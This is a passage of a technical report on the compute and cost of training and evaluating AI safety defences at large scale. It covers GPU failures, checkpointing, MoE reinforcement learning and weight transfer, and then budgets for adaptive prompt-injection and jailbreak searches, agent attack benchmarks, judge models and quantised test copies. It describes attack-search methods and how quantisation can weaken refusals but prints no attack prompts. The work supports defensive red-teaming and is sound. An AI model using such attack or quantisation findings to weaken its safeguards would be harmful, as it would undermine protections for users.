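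The run had 419 unexpected stops in 54 days, an average of one about every 3.1 hours. With 16,384 GPUs running, that is one stop for every 51,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a fine-tuning run on 256 GPUs would average one stop every 198 hours, or about 8 days. This estimate assumes that each GPU adds the same constant risk of failure in a small cluster as in a large one.

Newer records let us check that assumption. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recurring job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and that Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a much smaller cluster of 504 newer GPUs that pretrained Solar Open, a 102B MoE model. Lablup, which supplied the cluster's management software, counted 14 downtimes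 in 55 days.

| Cluster | GPUs | Mean time between stops | GPU-hours per stop | Same rate on 256 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 | 8 days |
| Meta, recurring job | 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 | 14 days |
| Meta, largest scale | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 | 5 days |
| Solar Open | 504 | 3.9 days | 48,000 | 8 days |

The second row assumes eight GPUs per server. At the Llama 3 rate, a run on 504 GPUs would stop every 4.2 days, close to the 3.9 days that Lablup observed, although 14 events are too few for a precise comparison. Proportional scaling works less well for the largest clusters. The rate at 32,000 GPUs would mean a failure every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, almost three times the interval Meta expects.

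Going by the table, a run on 256 GPUs would stop once every 5 to 14 days. A supervised fine-tuning run of a few hours will probably finish without a stop. A two-day reinforcement-learning run has about a 20% chance of at least one stop at the Llama 3 rate.

The causes of interruptions change as engineers fix the most common ones. In the 32,000-GPU job, faulty GPU computation caused only 7% of interruptions, after Meta began isolating malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. GPU memory was the largest cause, at 23%, followed by the devices on the PCIe connections inside each server, at 18%.

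### Checkpoints and the cost of a restart

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state. After a failure, the software loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since it was saved. The Solar Open run wrote about 20 GB from each of 60 servers, or 1.2 TB per checkpoint, which matches the optimiser state of a 102B model at 12 bytes per parameter. With the same number of bytes per parameter, a checkpoint takes about 4.9 TB for a 405B model and 12 TB for a trillion-parameter one.

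Frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in a failure, but saving them takes time. A standard approximation, the Young/Daly model, puts the best interval at

√(2 × time to save × mean time between failures).

If a save delays training by one minute, a 256-GPU run with a failure every 198 hours should save about every 2.6 hours. At 100,000 GPUs, with a failure every 18 minutes, the same formula gives an interval of 6 minutes. The formula assumes that failures are equally likely at any moment, which Lablup's records do not fully support, so its answer is a starting point.

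During most of the Solar Open run, the median interval between checkpoints was 2.2 hours, and loading one after a restart took a median of 31 minutes. A failure at a random moment would therefore mean repeating about 1.1 hours of work after half an hour of loading, or about 780 GPU-hours across the 480 GPUs used for training.

Automatic restarts helped, but they could not work when fewer than 60 healthy servers were available, because the job needed 60 at once. Lablup analysed 12 episodes in which software repeatedly tried to restart the job, usually every 11 minutes. A third of the episodes succeeded, compared with 12.5% of manual recoveries, and median downtime fell from 3.3 hours to 1.9.

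At 100,000 GPUs, a full restart takes up to 10 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues found that reconnecting the GPUs alone took 17 seconds at 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds at 98,000. With 10 of every 18 minutes lost to restarts, only 44% of the time goes to training.

Meta's solution divides the cluster into replicas, each a group of thousands of GPUs that holds a complete copy of the model and trains on its own data. If a GPU fails, only its replica restarts while the others continue. The recovering replica copies the current state from healthy GPUs and contributes a gradient of zero for the step it missed. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised useful time to 80%. In tests on 256 GPUs, the missed data had no significant effect on the final model.

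A fine-tuning team needs this system less, because a 10-minute stall every 8 days on 256 GPUs takes up less than 0.1% of the time. The team loses more time redoing the work done since the last checkpoint, and it can limit that loss by saving more often.

### Slow servers and faults that small tests miss

A straggler is a GPU or server that still works but runs slower than the others. At each step all the GPUs wait for the slowest, so one straggler can delay thousands. Stragglers are harder to find than broken GPUs because they often produce no error message.

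In the Solar Open cluster, operators repeatedly excluded some servers from training, partly because they had become slow. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions. The operators did not measure the speed of each training step, so they noticed slow servers only when they compared whole sessions. Lablup also cites an earlier study in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had hardware stragglers, with an average delay of about 35%. A second study it cites attributed most stragglers to uneven workloads, such as one pipeline stage having more work than the next, which replacing hardware would not fix.

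Meta looks for stragglers by recording when each GPU joins a group communication, since the last to join has kept the others waiting. When a job hangs completely, Meta's software traces which GPUs are waiting for which others. Salpekar and colleagues tested that software by injecting about 1,500 faults, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases.

Some faults appear only at full size. Starting the Solar Open run should have taken minutes but took more than 8 hours on 60 servers, although tests on two to four servers had shown no serious problem. The application was meant to read its data in large blocks, but the storage system received many small, scattered reads. Each server's traffic looked normal, but together the 60 servers overwhelmed the part of the storage system that tracks files. Engineers split the data into separate files for different GPUs and adjusted the storage settings,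 which cut start-up to under 8 minutes. A team that moves a defence from one server to 32 should therefore plan for a failed start, even if the same code runs perfectly at 8B.

### Silent data corruption

In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong number and reports no error. Training continues, and the wrong number can end up in the model's weights. Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to silent data corruption. In the later 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions came from corruption or other numerical errors, and engineers traced them all to seven servers. Some investigations took days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters in a single expert of the 2-trillion-parameter model suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

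Meta now looks for such servers by running the same short training job on many machines, with the same data and no randomness. Healthy machines produce identical checkpoints, so a checkpoint that differs points to a faulty server. If seven bad servers among roughly 4,000 is typical, a job on 32 servers has about a 5% chance of including one.

A jump of 10 million is easy to see once someone looks. Smaller errors may never attract attention. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, studied their effects in 7,664 pretraining runs. They simulated permanent defects in the circuits of an H100 GPU, recorded the resulting errors, and reproduced those errors on one of the 16 GPUs that were training a small GPT-2 model. They then compared the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, with that of a fault-free run. The results for the 124M-parameter model depended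 on the number format:

| Format | Within 1% of normal | Finished but altered | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16-bit) | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| BF16 (16-bit) | 67% | 6% | 27% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 58% | 0.5% | 42% |

Most runs survived, and faults in 1% of steps or fewer had no measurable effect on perplexity. Errors in the weight gradients did little harm because averaging across GPUs diluted them, but it did not dilute errors in the forward pass. Formats with higher crash rates also had fewer altered models, so a crash can be better than releasing a damaged model.

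Perplexity did not reveal all the damage. In some runs the loss curve looked normal while the weights moved steadily away from those of the fault-free run. When Tyagi and colleagues tested 355M-parameter models on two language-understanding tasks, even models with nearly normal perplexity scored lower. The study covers small models in pretraining, with one faulty GPU among 16, so its percentages do not carry over to fine-tuning a 405B model, and it did not test refusals. Still, it shows that a normal loss curve is weak evidence that hardware faults did not damage the model. If a defence works at 8B and fails at 405B, repeating the large run on different servers would help rule out a hardware cause, but few teams can afford to.

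### Tülu 3 405B: post-training on 256 GPUs

*Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) describes a complete post-training effort at this size by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 started with Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B and applied supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards only correct ones.

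The work needed 32 servers with 256 GPUs. For the reinforcement learning, Ai2 gave 16 GPUs the job of generating answers and used the other 240 for training. The weights do not fit on one server at 16 bits, so the generating copy used 16-way tensor parallelism across two. One iteration had three stages:

1. The 16 generating GPUs wrote answers to mathematics problems, which took about 550 seconds.
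2. The 240 training GPUs used the graded answers to update the model, which took about 1,500 seconds.
3. The training GPUs sent the new weights to the generating GPUs, which took about 25 seconds. For 810 GB, this means about 32 GB per second.

Ai2 used PPO with an 8B value model, instead of one as large as the main model, to save computation. This also saves memory. Not counting activations, at 16 bytes per trained parameter and 2 per frozen one, the 405B model, its frozen reference copy and the 8B value model need about 7.4 TB, or 31 GB for each of the 240 GPUs. A 405B value model would raise this to 13.8 TB, or 57 GB per GPU.

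If the stages ran one after another, an iteration would last 2,075 seconds. The 240 training GPUs would be idle for the 550 seconds of generation, and the 16 generating GPUs for the 1,500 seconds of training:

(240 × 550) + (16 × 1,500) = 156,000 GPU-seconds, or about 43 GPU-hours.

That idle time is 29% of the GPU time in each iteration. If generation and training overlapped completely, an iteration would take about 1,525 seconds and only the generating GPUs would be idle, for 950 seconds each. Idle time would fall to about 4%.

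The software was designed so that the generating GPUs would produce the next batch of answers while the training GPUs worked on the current one. The reported run time suggests that this overlap did not fully work at 405B. The run made 75 updates in 46 hours, or about 2,200 seconds per update. Running the two stages one after the other would take 43 hours, and overlapping them completely would take only 32. Restarts could also explain the extra time, so the figures are not conclusive.

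At the Llama 3 failure rate, a 46-hour run on 256 GPUs should have about 0.2 unexpected stops, but Ai2 had to restart its runs fairly often. Besides hardware failures, it describes timeouts in NCCL, the NVIDIA library that GPUs use to communicate, and synchronisation problems that needed close monitoring. The weight transfer worked only after the developers of the generation software suggested a fix. For a team using new software at a new size, the hardware failure rate is therefore a lower limit on how often runs will stop.

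The final reinforcement-learning runs at three sizes used very different amounts of GPU time:

| Model | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 8 | 65 | 520 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 48 | 60 | 2,880 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 256 | 46 | 11,776 |

The runs differed in length, so these costs cover different amounts of training. The 405B run ended early because the team had used up its computing budget. It completed 75 updates of 1,856 answers each, a little under half of the 300,000 answers set for the full run. Scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, had risen by more than 5 points after 25 updates and were still rising at the end.

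The budget also left little room for tuning. Ai2 followed the rule that larger models should get lower learning rates, using 3 × 10⁻⁷ at 8B and 1 × 10⁻⁷ at both 70B and 405B for reinforcement learning. The 70B model stayed unusually close to its starting point, probably because of the low learning rate, the team thought. A higher rate had earlier moved the model too far from that point and lowered its average score.

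The training data also changed with model size. The smaller models benefited from a mixture of mathematics and instruction-following tasks, while the 405B model did better when trained only on MATH problems. The training was therefore not quite the same at 8B and 405B. To separate such differences from the effect of size, a study would have to report how much training changed each model, as well as its final scores.

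### Reinforcement learning with agents and very large MoE models

Ai2's model answered short mathematics problems. Developers now also train agents that carry out long tasks by running commands in an isolated test environment called a sandbox. This moves much of the computing from training to generation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve reinforcement-learning jobs with more than 80 million attempts at tasks. Their capacity reached 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for generation. That is about 4.5 generating GPUs for each training GPU, whereas Ai2 had one generating GPU for every 15 training GPUs.

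Much smaller clusters can now train very large models. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on RadixArk's open-source post-training system Miles, describes a run with GLM-5.2, an MoE model with 744B total and 40B active parameters. The run used 64 GPUs, half for generation and half for training. GLM-5.2 attempted coding tasks at a command line, with up to 30 turns or one hour per attempt, and each task's test script graded the result.

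Memory limits determined most of the setup. The optimiser state, split across 32 training GPUs, came to 279 GB per GPU, more than each could hold, so the software kept it on disk and loaded it piece by piece during each update. The median step took 263 seconds for 64 attempts. At that speed, the run's 100 steps would take about 7 hours, or 470 GPU-hours. The average reward rose from 0.44 to 0.56, but it is impossible to tell from one run how much of the rise was chance.

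Attempts at long tasks vary greatly in length. If training had to wait for the slowest attempt in each batch, most GPUs would be idle, so Miles generates and trains at the same time. The weights may then change several times during a one-hour attempt, so some of the data comes from older versions of the model. Miles labels each group of attempts with the age of the oldest weights used in it and discards groups above a chosen limit. If generation outpaces training, more groups become too old, and the GPU time spent on them is wasted.

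Crashes in the test environment can also corrupt the learning signal. *K2-Horizon* points out that this happens when an attempt that failed because of the infrastructure receives a reward of zero. If an agent correctly ignores an instruction planted in a web page and its sandbox then crashes, a score of zero would train the agent away from the behaviour the developer wants. This can happen more often in runs that depend on more machines, so the software has to separate infrastructure failures from wrong answers.

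### Sending new weights to the generating GPUs

After each update, the generating GPUs need the new weights. In the simplest method, broadcast, the training side sends the same data to every generating GPU, including parts that some of them do not need. With peer-to-peer transfer, many training GPUs send at once, and each generating GPU receives only its own share. *Miles v0.1* compares the two:

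| Model | Servers on each side | Broadcast | Peer-to-peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 2 | 2.7 s | 2.2 s |
| GLM-5, 744B | 16 | 58.3 s | 8.5 s |
| Kimi K2, 1T | 32 | 53.3 s | 7.2 s |

Peer-to-peer transfer gains its speed from many servers sending and receiving in parallel. On a single server, it was up to 70% slower than broadcast, so a team that tests only a small model on one server could pick the wrong method for a large one.

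Miles can also compare the new weights with the previous version and send, through shared storage, only the bytes that changed. This is suitable when the training and generation clusters have no fast link between them. With LoRA the transfer is even smaller, because only the added matrices change.

A transfer can miss part of the model without any error message, and the generating GPUs then produce answers from a mixture of old and new weights. To detect this, Miles can fill the generating copy with random numbers before the first transfer and compare every weight with the original afterwards. Any part the transfer missed will still contain random numbers. A safety team could run the same check before attacking a newly trained defence, to make sure it is testing the model it trained.

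### When two programs disagree about the same model

Training and generation usually run on different software, one optimised for computing gradients and the other for producing text quickly. The two programs do the same calculations in different orders and sometimes at different precision, so the same weights give slightly different probabilities. Reinforcement learning uses those probabilities to set how strongly each generated token changes the model.

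A common correction uses the ratio

r = probability in the training program / probability in the generating program.

If a token had a probability of 0.30 when it was generated and the training program assigns it 0.24, the ratio r is 0.8 and the token counts for a little less in the update. A very large ratio could let one token dominate the update. To prevent this, one option in Miles treats any ratio above 2 as 2, and another removes the token from the update. The GLM-5.2 run used the first option, and a gap between the two programs still persisted throughout, although it did not grow.

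The disagreement tends to be worse in MoE models. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* explains that a tiny numerical difference can change which experts the router selects. Suppose the generating program sends a token to experts 2 and 7, and the training program sends it to experts 2 and 8. The update then changes expert 8, which had no part in producing the token, instead of expert 7. Over many layers and thousands of updates, these errors can build up until training collapses.

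Routing replay prevents this by recording the experts used in generation and forcing the training program to use them again. The records take up roughly 60 MB of memory for a sequence of about 32,000 tokens in a model with 60 MoE layers and eight active experts. Replay cannot correct for answers generated with older weights. RadixArk expects it to help less when generation and training overlap, and left it off in the GLM-5.2 run.

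Even if both programs agree perfectly, the router still changes during training. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) considers two ways to hold it steady. Reusing the old router's scores stops the router from learning, because no gradient reaches it. Reusing only the old router's choice of experts constrains it less. The paper's own method, router shift, accounts for how far routing has moved from the old model. It made training more stable in tests that included a number puzzle and a Qwen2.5 MoE model.

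Uneven routing can also slow a run. If many tokens go to the same expert, the GPU that holds it falls behind and the others have to wait for it. In reinforcement learning, the experts that receive the most tokens can change within a single training step. *Harnessing Routing Foresight for Micro-step-level MoE load balancing in RL Post-training* (2026) uses the routing recorded during generation to predict the load and rearrange the work in advance. On 64 GPUs, this made training up to 1.45 times as fast as with existing systems.

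*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a report on a trillion-parameter MoE model, combines several of these corrections. Its developers compared the two programs operation by operation, kept the routing consistent and reduced the influence of the tokens on which the programs disagreed most. They report that training with 8-bit numbers then behaved like training with 16-bit numbers, but the comparison they show used a 30B model.

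So far, the two programs can be made to agree exactly only for small models. Miles can make them produce identical probabilities for every generated token by forcing both to carry out each operation in the same way, which slows generation. It supports this for two dense Qwen3 models, with 0.6B and 4B parameters. At larger sizes, a team has to measure the disagreement and correct for it. The mismatch also matters for safety tests, because users interact with the model through generation software. A defence that barely passes when the training program calculates the probabilities may fail in use, so teams should run the attacks with the same software and number format that they will use to serve the model.

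### What a smaller team can use

Publicly available code does not guarantee a working system at this scale. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains how Ai2's training library could support supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on large MoE models, but reports no complete run of any of them. Some of the models that Miles supports have had a full-scale run, but others have been tested only on a version with fewer layers.

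For the largest open models, LoRA may be the only practical choice. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and Alibaba released the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8, the Miles developers prepared same-day LoRA training recipes because full training would not fit on their cluster. This favours defences that work as small additions to a frozen model, since a defence that requires changes to all the weights may be impossible to test at that size.

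LoRA also lets several users share one copy of a large model. An experimental feature in *Miles v0.1* trains multiple sets of LoRA matrices at once, each with its own data, reward and optimiser state. Hosted fine-tuning services such as Thinking Machines' Tinker share models in a similar way. The customer supplies the data and controls the training through an interface, while the provider runs the GPUs and handles failures and weight transfers.

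Sharing can make small experiments much cheaper, because holding a large MoE model in memory costs a lot compared with the computation needed to train it. Kimi K2 has 32B active parameters, so training on a million tokens takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. This takes 8 minutes on one GPU at the speed Meta reached in pretraining, or about half an hour at a tenth of the chip's peak speed. But a team that runs the model itself needs at least 25 GPUs with 80 GB each just to hold the frozen 16-bit weights, and must pay for all of them while it debugs its code or waits for results. To judge a service's price per million tokens, a team can compare it with the price of half an hour on one GPU.

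A shared service suits defences that consist of new training data or a new reward. Methods that alter the original weights or work on the model's internal states need deeper access, which an interface for training LoRA matrices may not provide.

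## What it costs to test a defence on a large model

Fine-tuning a defence takes a few passes through a fixed dataset, while a strong test attacks the finished model and may run it millions of times. When Chen and colleagues trained their prompt-injection defence, the 70B version took 7 hours on eight H200 GPUs, or 56 GPU-hours. The 8B version took at most half an hour on eight H100s, or 4 GPU-hours. Their most demanding test can take many times more GPU-hours than the training.

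### One adaptive test, worked through

The test is an adaptive attack that works by automatic search. It covers 208 prompts, takes up to 500 steps per prompt and scores up to 512 candidates per step:

208 × 500 × 512 ≈ 53 million candidate evaluations.

Scoring a candidate takes one forward pass, which uses 2 FLOPs per parameter per token. If each candidate has 200 tokens, the search processes about 10.6 billion tokens, which takes 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs on a 70B model. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, that is roughly 1,000 GPU-hours. The prices below use the $2.50 per H100-hour assumed in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

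| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours to fine-tune the defence | 4 | 56 | – |
| GPU-hours for one adaptive test, upper bound | 118 | 1,035 | 5,990 |
| Price of that test | $300 | $2,600 | $15,000 |

These figures are upper bounds, because the search stops on a prompt once an attack succeeds. It checks for success after the first step and then at every twentieth step. At 70B it succeeded on 47% of the prompts, so the other 110 ran to the 500-step limit and account for about 550 GPU-hours. Early stopping therefore saves the least compute on the best defences, and a model that resisted every attack would need the full amount.

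Caching the opening text that all candidates for a prompt share saves more. Software can process that text once, keep the result in the key-value cache and run only the tokens that differ. If the candidates share their first 150 of 200 tokens, the bound at 70B falls to about 260 GPU-hours. However, the estimate assumes 40% of peak, which is a good speed for a research cluster. At a tenth of peak, the adaptive test's GPU-hours and cost would quadruple.

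The static version of the same test is far cheaper. It applies six fixed attack techniques to the 208 prompts, so the model writes only 1,248 answers.

A team also has to choose settings for its defence. Suppose it tries three learning rates with three random seeds each. At 70B, training the nine models takes about 500 GPU-hours, and running the adaptive test on all of them takes up to 9,300. Using static attacks to pick one model for the adaptive test would save compute, but the setting that does best against static attacks may not be the one that best resists adaptive ones.

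### Agent tasks

Test cases are longer for agents. AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks Chen and colleagues used, has 97 ordinary tasks for an agent with tools. It combines these with injected instructions to make 949 attack cases, so measuring security takes about ten times as many runs as measuring utility. Each run can fill a context of 16,000 tokens. An adaptive search with candidates of that length would need 80 times the computation of the worked example, or more than 80,000 GPU-hours at 70B without caching. This is probably why Chen and colleagues ran their adaptive search on short instructions and used fixed attacks on agents.

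*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) is the best public record of what ordinary agent runs cost. It reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 per run. At that average, testing one fixed attack on AgentDojo's 949 attack cases would cost about $1,750. Testing against an attacker who tries 100 variations on each case would cost about $175,000.

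Costs vary widely around the average. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web search and reasoning, Hugging Face lists prices from $7.80 to $2,829 for one agent's full run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the HAL benchmarks at about $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) gives several hundred dollars for a single pass of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and notes that a development cycle can include dozens of passes. Published prices are also an unreliable basis for a budget. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that leaderboard costs differed from standardised token-based estimates by a factor of up to 11.7.

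These tests are hard to shrink. Researchers can cut some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, Hugging Face reports reductions of only 2 to 3.5 times. Those methods preserve rankings of ability, so a subset of tasks that ranks agents correctly may leave out the few cases where a defence fails.

Stopping each agent early also reduces the cost of testing. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A tight limit could make a defence look better than it is, because the agent might run out of compute before it completes the attacker's goal, or the test might miss damage that appears only in long tasks.

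### Judge models

A program can check the outcome of some attacks, for example by looking for a particular word in the answer. For harmful requests, researchers usually use another language model, called the judge, to decide whether the answer really helps. Better judges can cost much more. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce research papers, Hugging Face puts grading at $66 per paper with a small judge model and about $830 with a larger one.

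A cheap judge model can miss many harmful replies. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared a 14B judge with human labels. In one attack test on the 3B version of Qwen2.5, the judge flagged 21% of the replies as harmful, while the estimate from human labels was 38%. Much of the gap came from another cost-saving measure, a 128-token limit that cut off many replies just as the model began to comply. The human labels counted those replies as harmful, but the judge tended to flag a reply only if it contained the harmful content itself.

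Agreement between two model judges is weaker evidence than agreement between a model judge and people, because both models could make the same mistakes. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) had a second, stronger model relabel 11,470 answers. Its labels matched the first judge's on 90% of them, and the main findings did not change.

### Small samples and repeated runs

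Expensive cases lead to small samples. WASP, a web-navigation benchmark, has 84 attack cases, and the defended 70B model of Chen and colleagues completed the attacker's goal in none of them. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of seeing no success in 84 independent cases would be (1 − p)⁸⁴. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which that chance drops to 2.5%:

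(1 − p)⁸⁴ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/84) ≈ 4.3%.

The result is therefore compatible with any attack success rate from 0 to 4.3%. A team would need about 370 cases with no successful attacks to bring the upper end below 1%. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, but WASP builds its 84 from only two user tasks and 42 injected goals, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The benchmark's utility test has only 37 tasks, so the interval around the defended model's score of 59.5% runs from 42% to 75%.

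In the worked example, 208 prompts give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way when the attack succeeds about half the time. Testing 50 prompts would cut the cost by three quarters but double the margin to 14 points. If a team compares an 8B and a 70B model on 208 separate prompts each, it cannot reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points. Running the same prompts on both models and comparing the results prompt by prompt can make smaller differences detectable.

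Testing with more prompts does not remove the randomness of training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this randomness for the Canadian AI Safety Institute in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two ordinary instruction datasets, using five random seeds for each combination and saving the model after each of five passes through the data. Further runs on answers that the Llama model had written brought the total to 150 checkpoints. They tested each checkpoint on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench and recorded the share it fulfilled.

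Fine-tuning on the ordinary datasets made every model more harmful, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on the same data with the same settings fulfilled from 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Testing a single model repeatedly also gave different scores, and the spread was generally wider after fine-tuning than before. One model refused an offensive request in one test and responded to it with racist abuse in another. If the team had trained only one Llama model, chance could have reversed its conclusion about whether sampling answers more randomly makes the model less safe.

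A nine-point range from the seed alone is as large as many of the differences that a study of scale would be designed to detect. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to weigh the value of five runs on one model against single runs on five models. At 70B, five seeds of the defence in the worked example would take up to 5,500 GPU-hours to train and test, or nearly $14,000. Fraser and colleagues used small models because they had limited computing power, so their study doesn't show whether the spread shrinks at 70B.

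Repeated runs also matter when testing agents. Hugging Face estimates that running the HAL evaluation eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. In security tests, repeated runs reduce noise and also account for an attacker's ability to try again. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 34% chance of working at least once in eight independent attempts.

### Testing a quantised copy

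A team short of GPUs may attack a 4-bit copy of a 70B model, which needs a quarter of the memory. Whether a quantised copy has the same safety behaviour as the original depends on the number of bits, the model and how the software rounds the weights.

The evidence suggests that 8-bit quantization has little effect on overall safety results. Kaya tested three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and found that their rates of harmful answers changed by at most 1.2 points. Verdicts changed on 3% to 10% of individual prompts, but the changes cancelled out. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) found no significant change at 8 bits in how often small models refused harmless questions. In Kadadekar's tests, 8-bit quantization changed refusal rates by at most 2.6 points.

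Reducing a model to 4-bit precision can raise or lower its safety scores. In Kaya's study, harmful answers from Qwen2.5-3B rose from 18% to 24% in one kind of attack test, while Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with a set of jailbreak prompts fell from 45% at full precision to 35%. The third model showed no significant change. Kaya then added random errors of the same size as the rounding errors. Their average effect was close to zero, whereas scaling the real rounding error up or down changed behaviour almost in proportion. The shift therefore came from the specific pattern of rounding. Another popular 4-bit format did not shift either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B.

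This helps to explain why studies disagree even about the same model. Kadadekar found that refusal rates for harmful requests were 21 to 23 percentage points lower in two 4-bit versions of Llama-3.2-3B than in the original, while Kaya, using another format and other prompts, found a change in the opposite direction. Averaging over several models can hide changes in individual ones. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, the models together refused 18.6% of harmless questions at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits, but one model's rate rose by 22 points and another's fell by 15.

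Ordinary quality scores are a poor guide to whether quantization has reduced a model's refusals. Kadadekar tested 51 combinations of model and number format, and in nine of them text quality held steady or improved while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of those nine were among the 11 that used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B kept its medical accuracy better than any other model at 4 bits, but its refusal rate on harmful medical requests dropped from 37% to 31%.

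Larger models may tolerate rounding better. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models on SORRY-Bench. Rounding to 4 bits raised the share of unsafe requests fulfilled from 57% to 78% for the 1.7B model and from 15% to 19% for the 4B model. Part of the 1.7B model's increase is probably due to broken text, because a check for repetition flagged 42% of its 4-bit answers as incoherent, up from 3%. Two small models are weak evidence for a trend, and the results here all come from models of 8B or less.

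A study of transfer across scale that tests an 8B model at 16 bits and a 70B model at 4 bits mixes the effect of size with the effect of rounding. Using the same format at both sizes reduces the problem but may not remove it, since rounding can affect the two models differently. An 8-bit copy of a 70B model takes 70 GB, half the size of the 16-bit original, and on current evidence is a much safer stand-in than a 4-bit copy. A team can also run a sample of its prompts on the 16-bit model to check whether the rates match.

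### Shorter searches, smaller siblings and paid APIs

Cutting the search from 500 steps to 100 divides its maximum compute by five, but it misses every attack that needs more than 100 steps, so the measured attack success rate can only go down. If a team gives the 8B model 500 steps and the 70B model 100, the defence may appear to improve with size only because the attack was weaker. TamperBench, a benchmark of resistance to tampering, also ran a reduced search at 70B. Tuning the defence too little at 70B may instead make it appear to get worse with size.

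A team can also run the search on a small model from the same family and replay the attacks it finds on the large one. This cuts the 1,000 GPU-hours to about 120. But the attacks are adapted to the small model and fixed before they are tried on the large one, so a low success rate on the large model may mean only that they did not transfer.

Testing through a paid API removes the need for GPUs but can still be expensive. At the September 2025 prices that Kapoor and colleagues list, processing the worked example's 10.6 billion tokens as input would have cost about $1,100 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $160,000 with Claude Opus 4.1. An API that returns only text also rules out tests that need the model's weights or internal states.

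Testers also can't always tell which version of a model an API is serving. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights behind the same address without notice, and that resellers may supply differently quantised copies under one name. Given the evidence on 4-bit rounding, the difference in quantisation alone could change a test's results. Commercial systems may also include filters and other defences around the model, so Chen and colleagues treat their API results as reference points and draw no conclusions about which underlying model is more secure.

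Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and each run cost $17 or $38, depending on the dataset. The model became less harmful, whereas the open models had become more harmful. They inferred that OpenAI had built safety measures into the service, which meant the experiment could not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Partway through the study, OpenAI flagged their account for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because of ten SORRY-Bench questions, and they finished without those questions.

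### Shared access to the internals of large models

Some defences act on a model's internal states, and some tests look for changes there that are not visible in its answers. Researchers who cannot host a model with more than 100B parameters can do some of this work through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the system. A researcher uses NNsight, an open-source Python package, to write an experiment that specifies which internal values to read or change. NNsight turns these instructions into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF, which runs it on a model already loaded across several GPUs and returns the results.

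Many researchers can use the same loaded copy of a model, and a job may last only a fraction of a second. As with shared fine-tuning services, no team has to pay to keep the weights in memory between experiments. Users can develop a method on a small model on their own machine, then run the same code on a large one. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B among the available models, and NDIF offers to load others, including checkpoints, on demand. Access is free for research and education, but users need a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one.

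NDIF's hardware limits what a safety team can do with it. NDIF runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. NCSA's *Delta* lists eight servers with eight 141 GB H200 GPUs each. One server has 1,128 GB of GPU memory, enough for the 810 GB of weights in a 405B model at 16 bits, with room for a cache. A trillion-parameter model would need two servers. The adaptive test from the worked example could take about 6,000 GPU-hours at 405B, or almost four days on all 64 of Delta's H200s. NDIF is therefore better suited to short experiments on internal states than to large attack searches. It is also an inference service, so a team has to train its defence somewhere else.

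## Controlled experiments that vary model size

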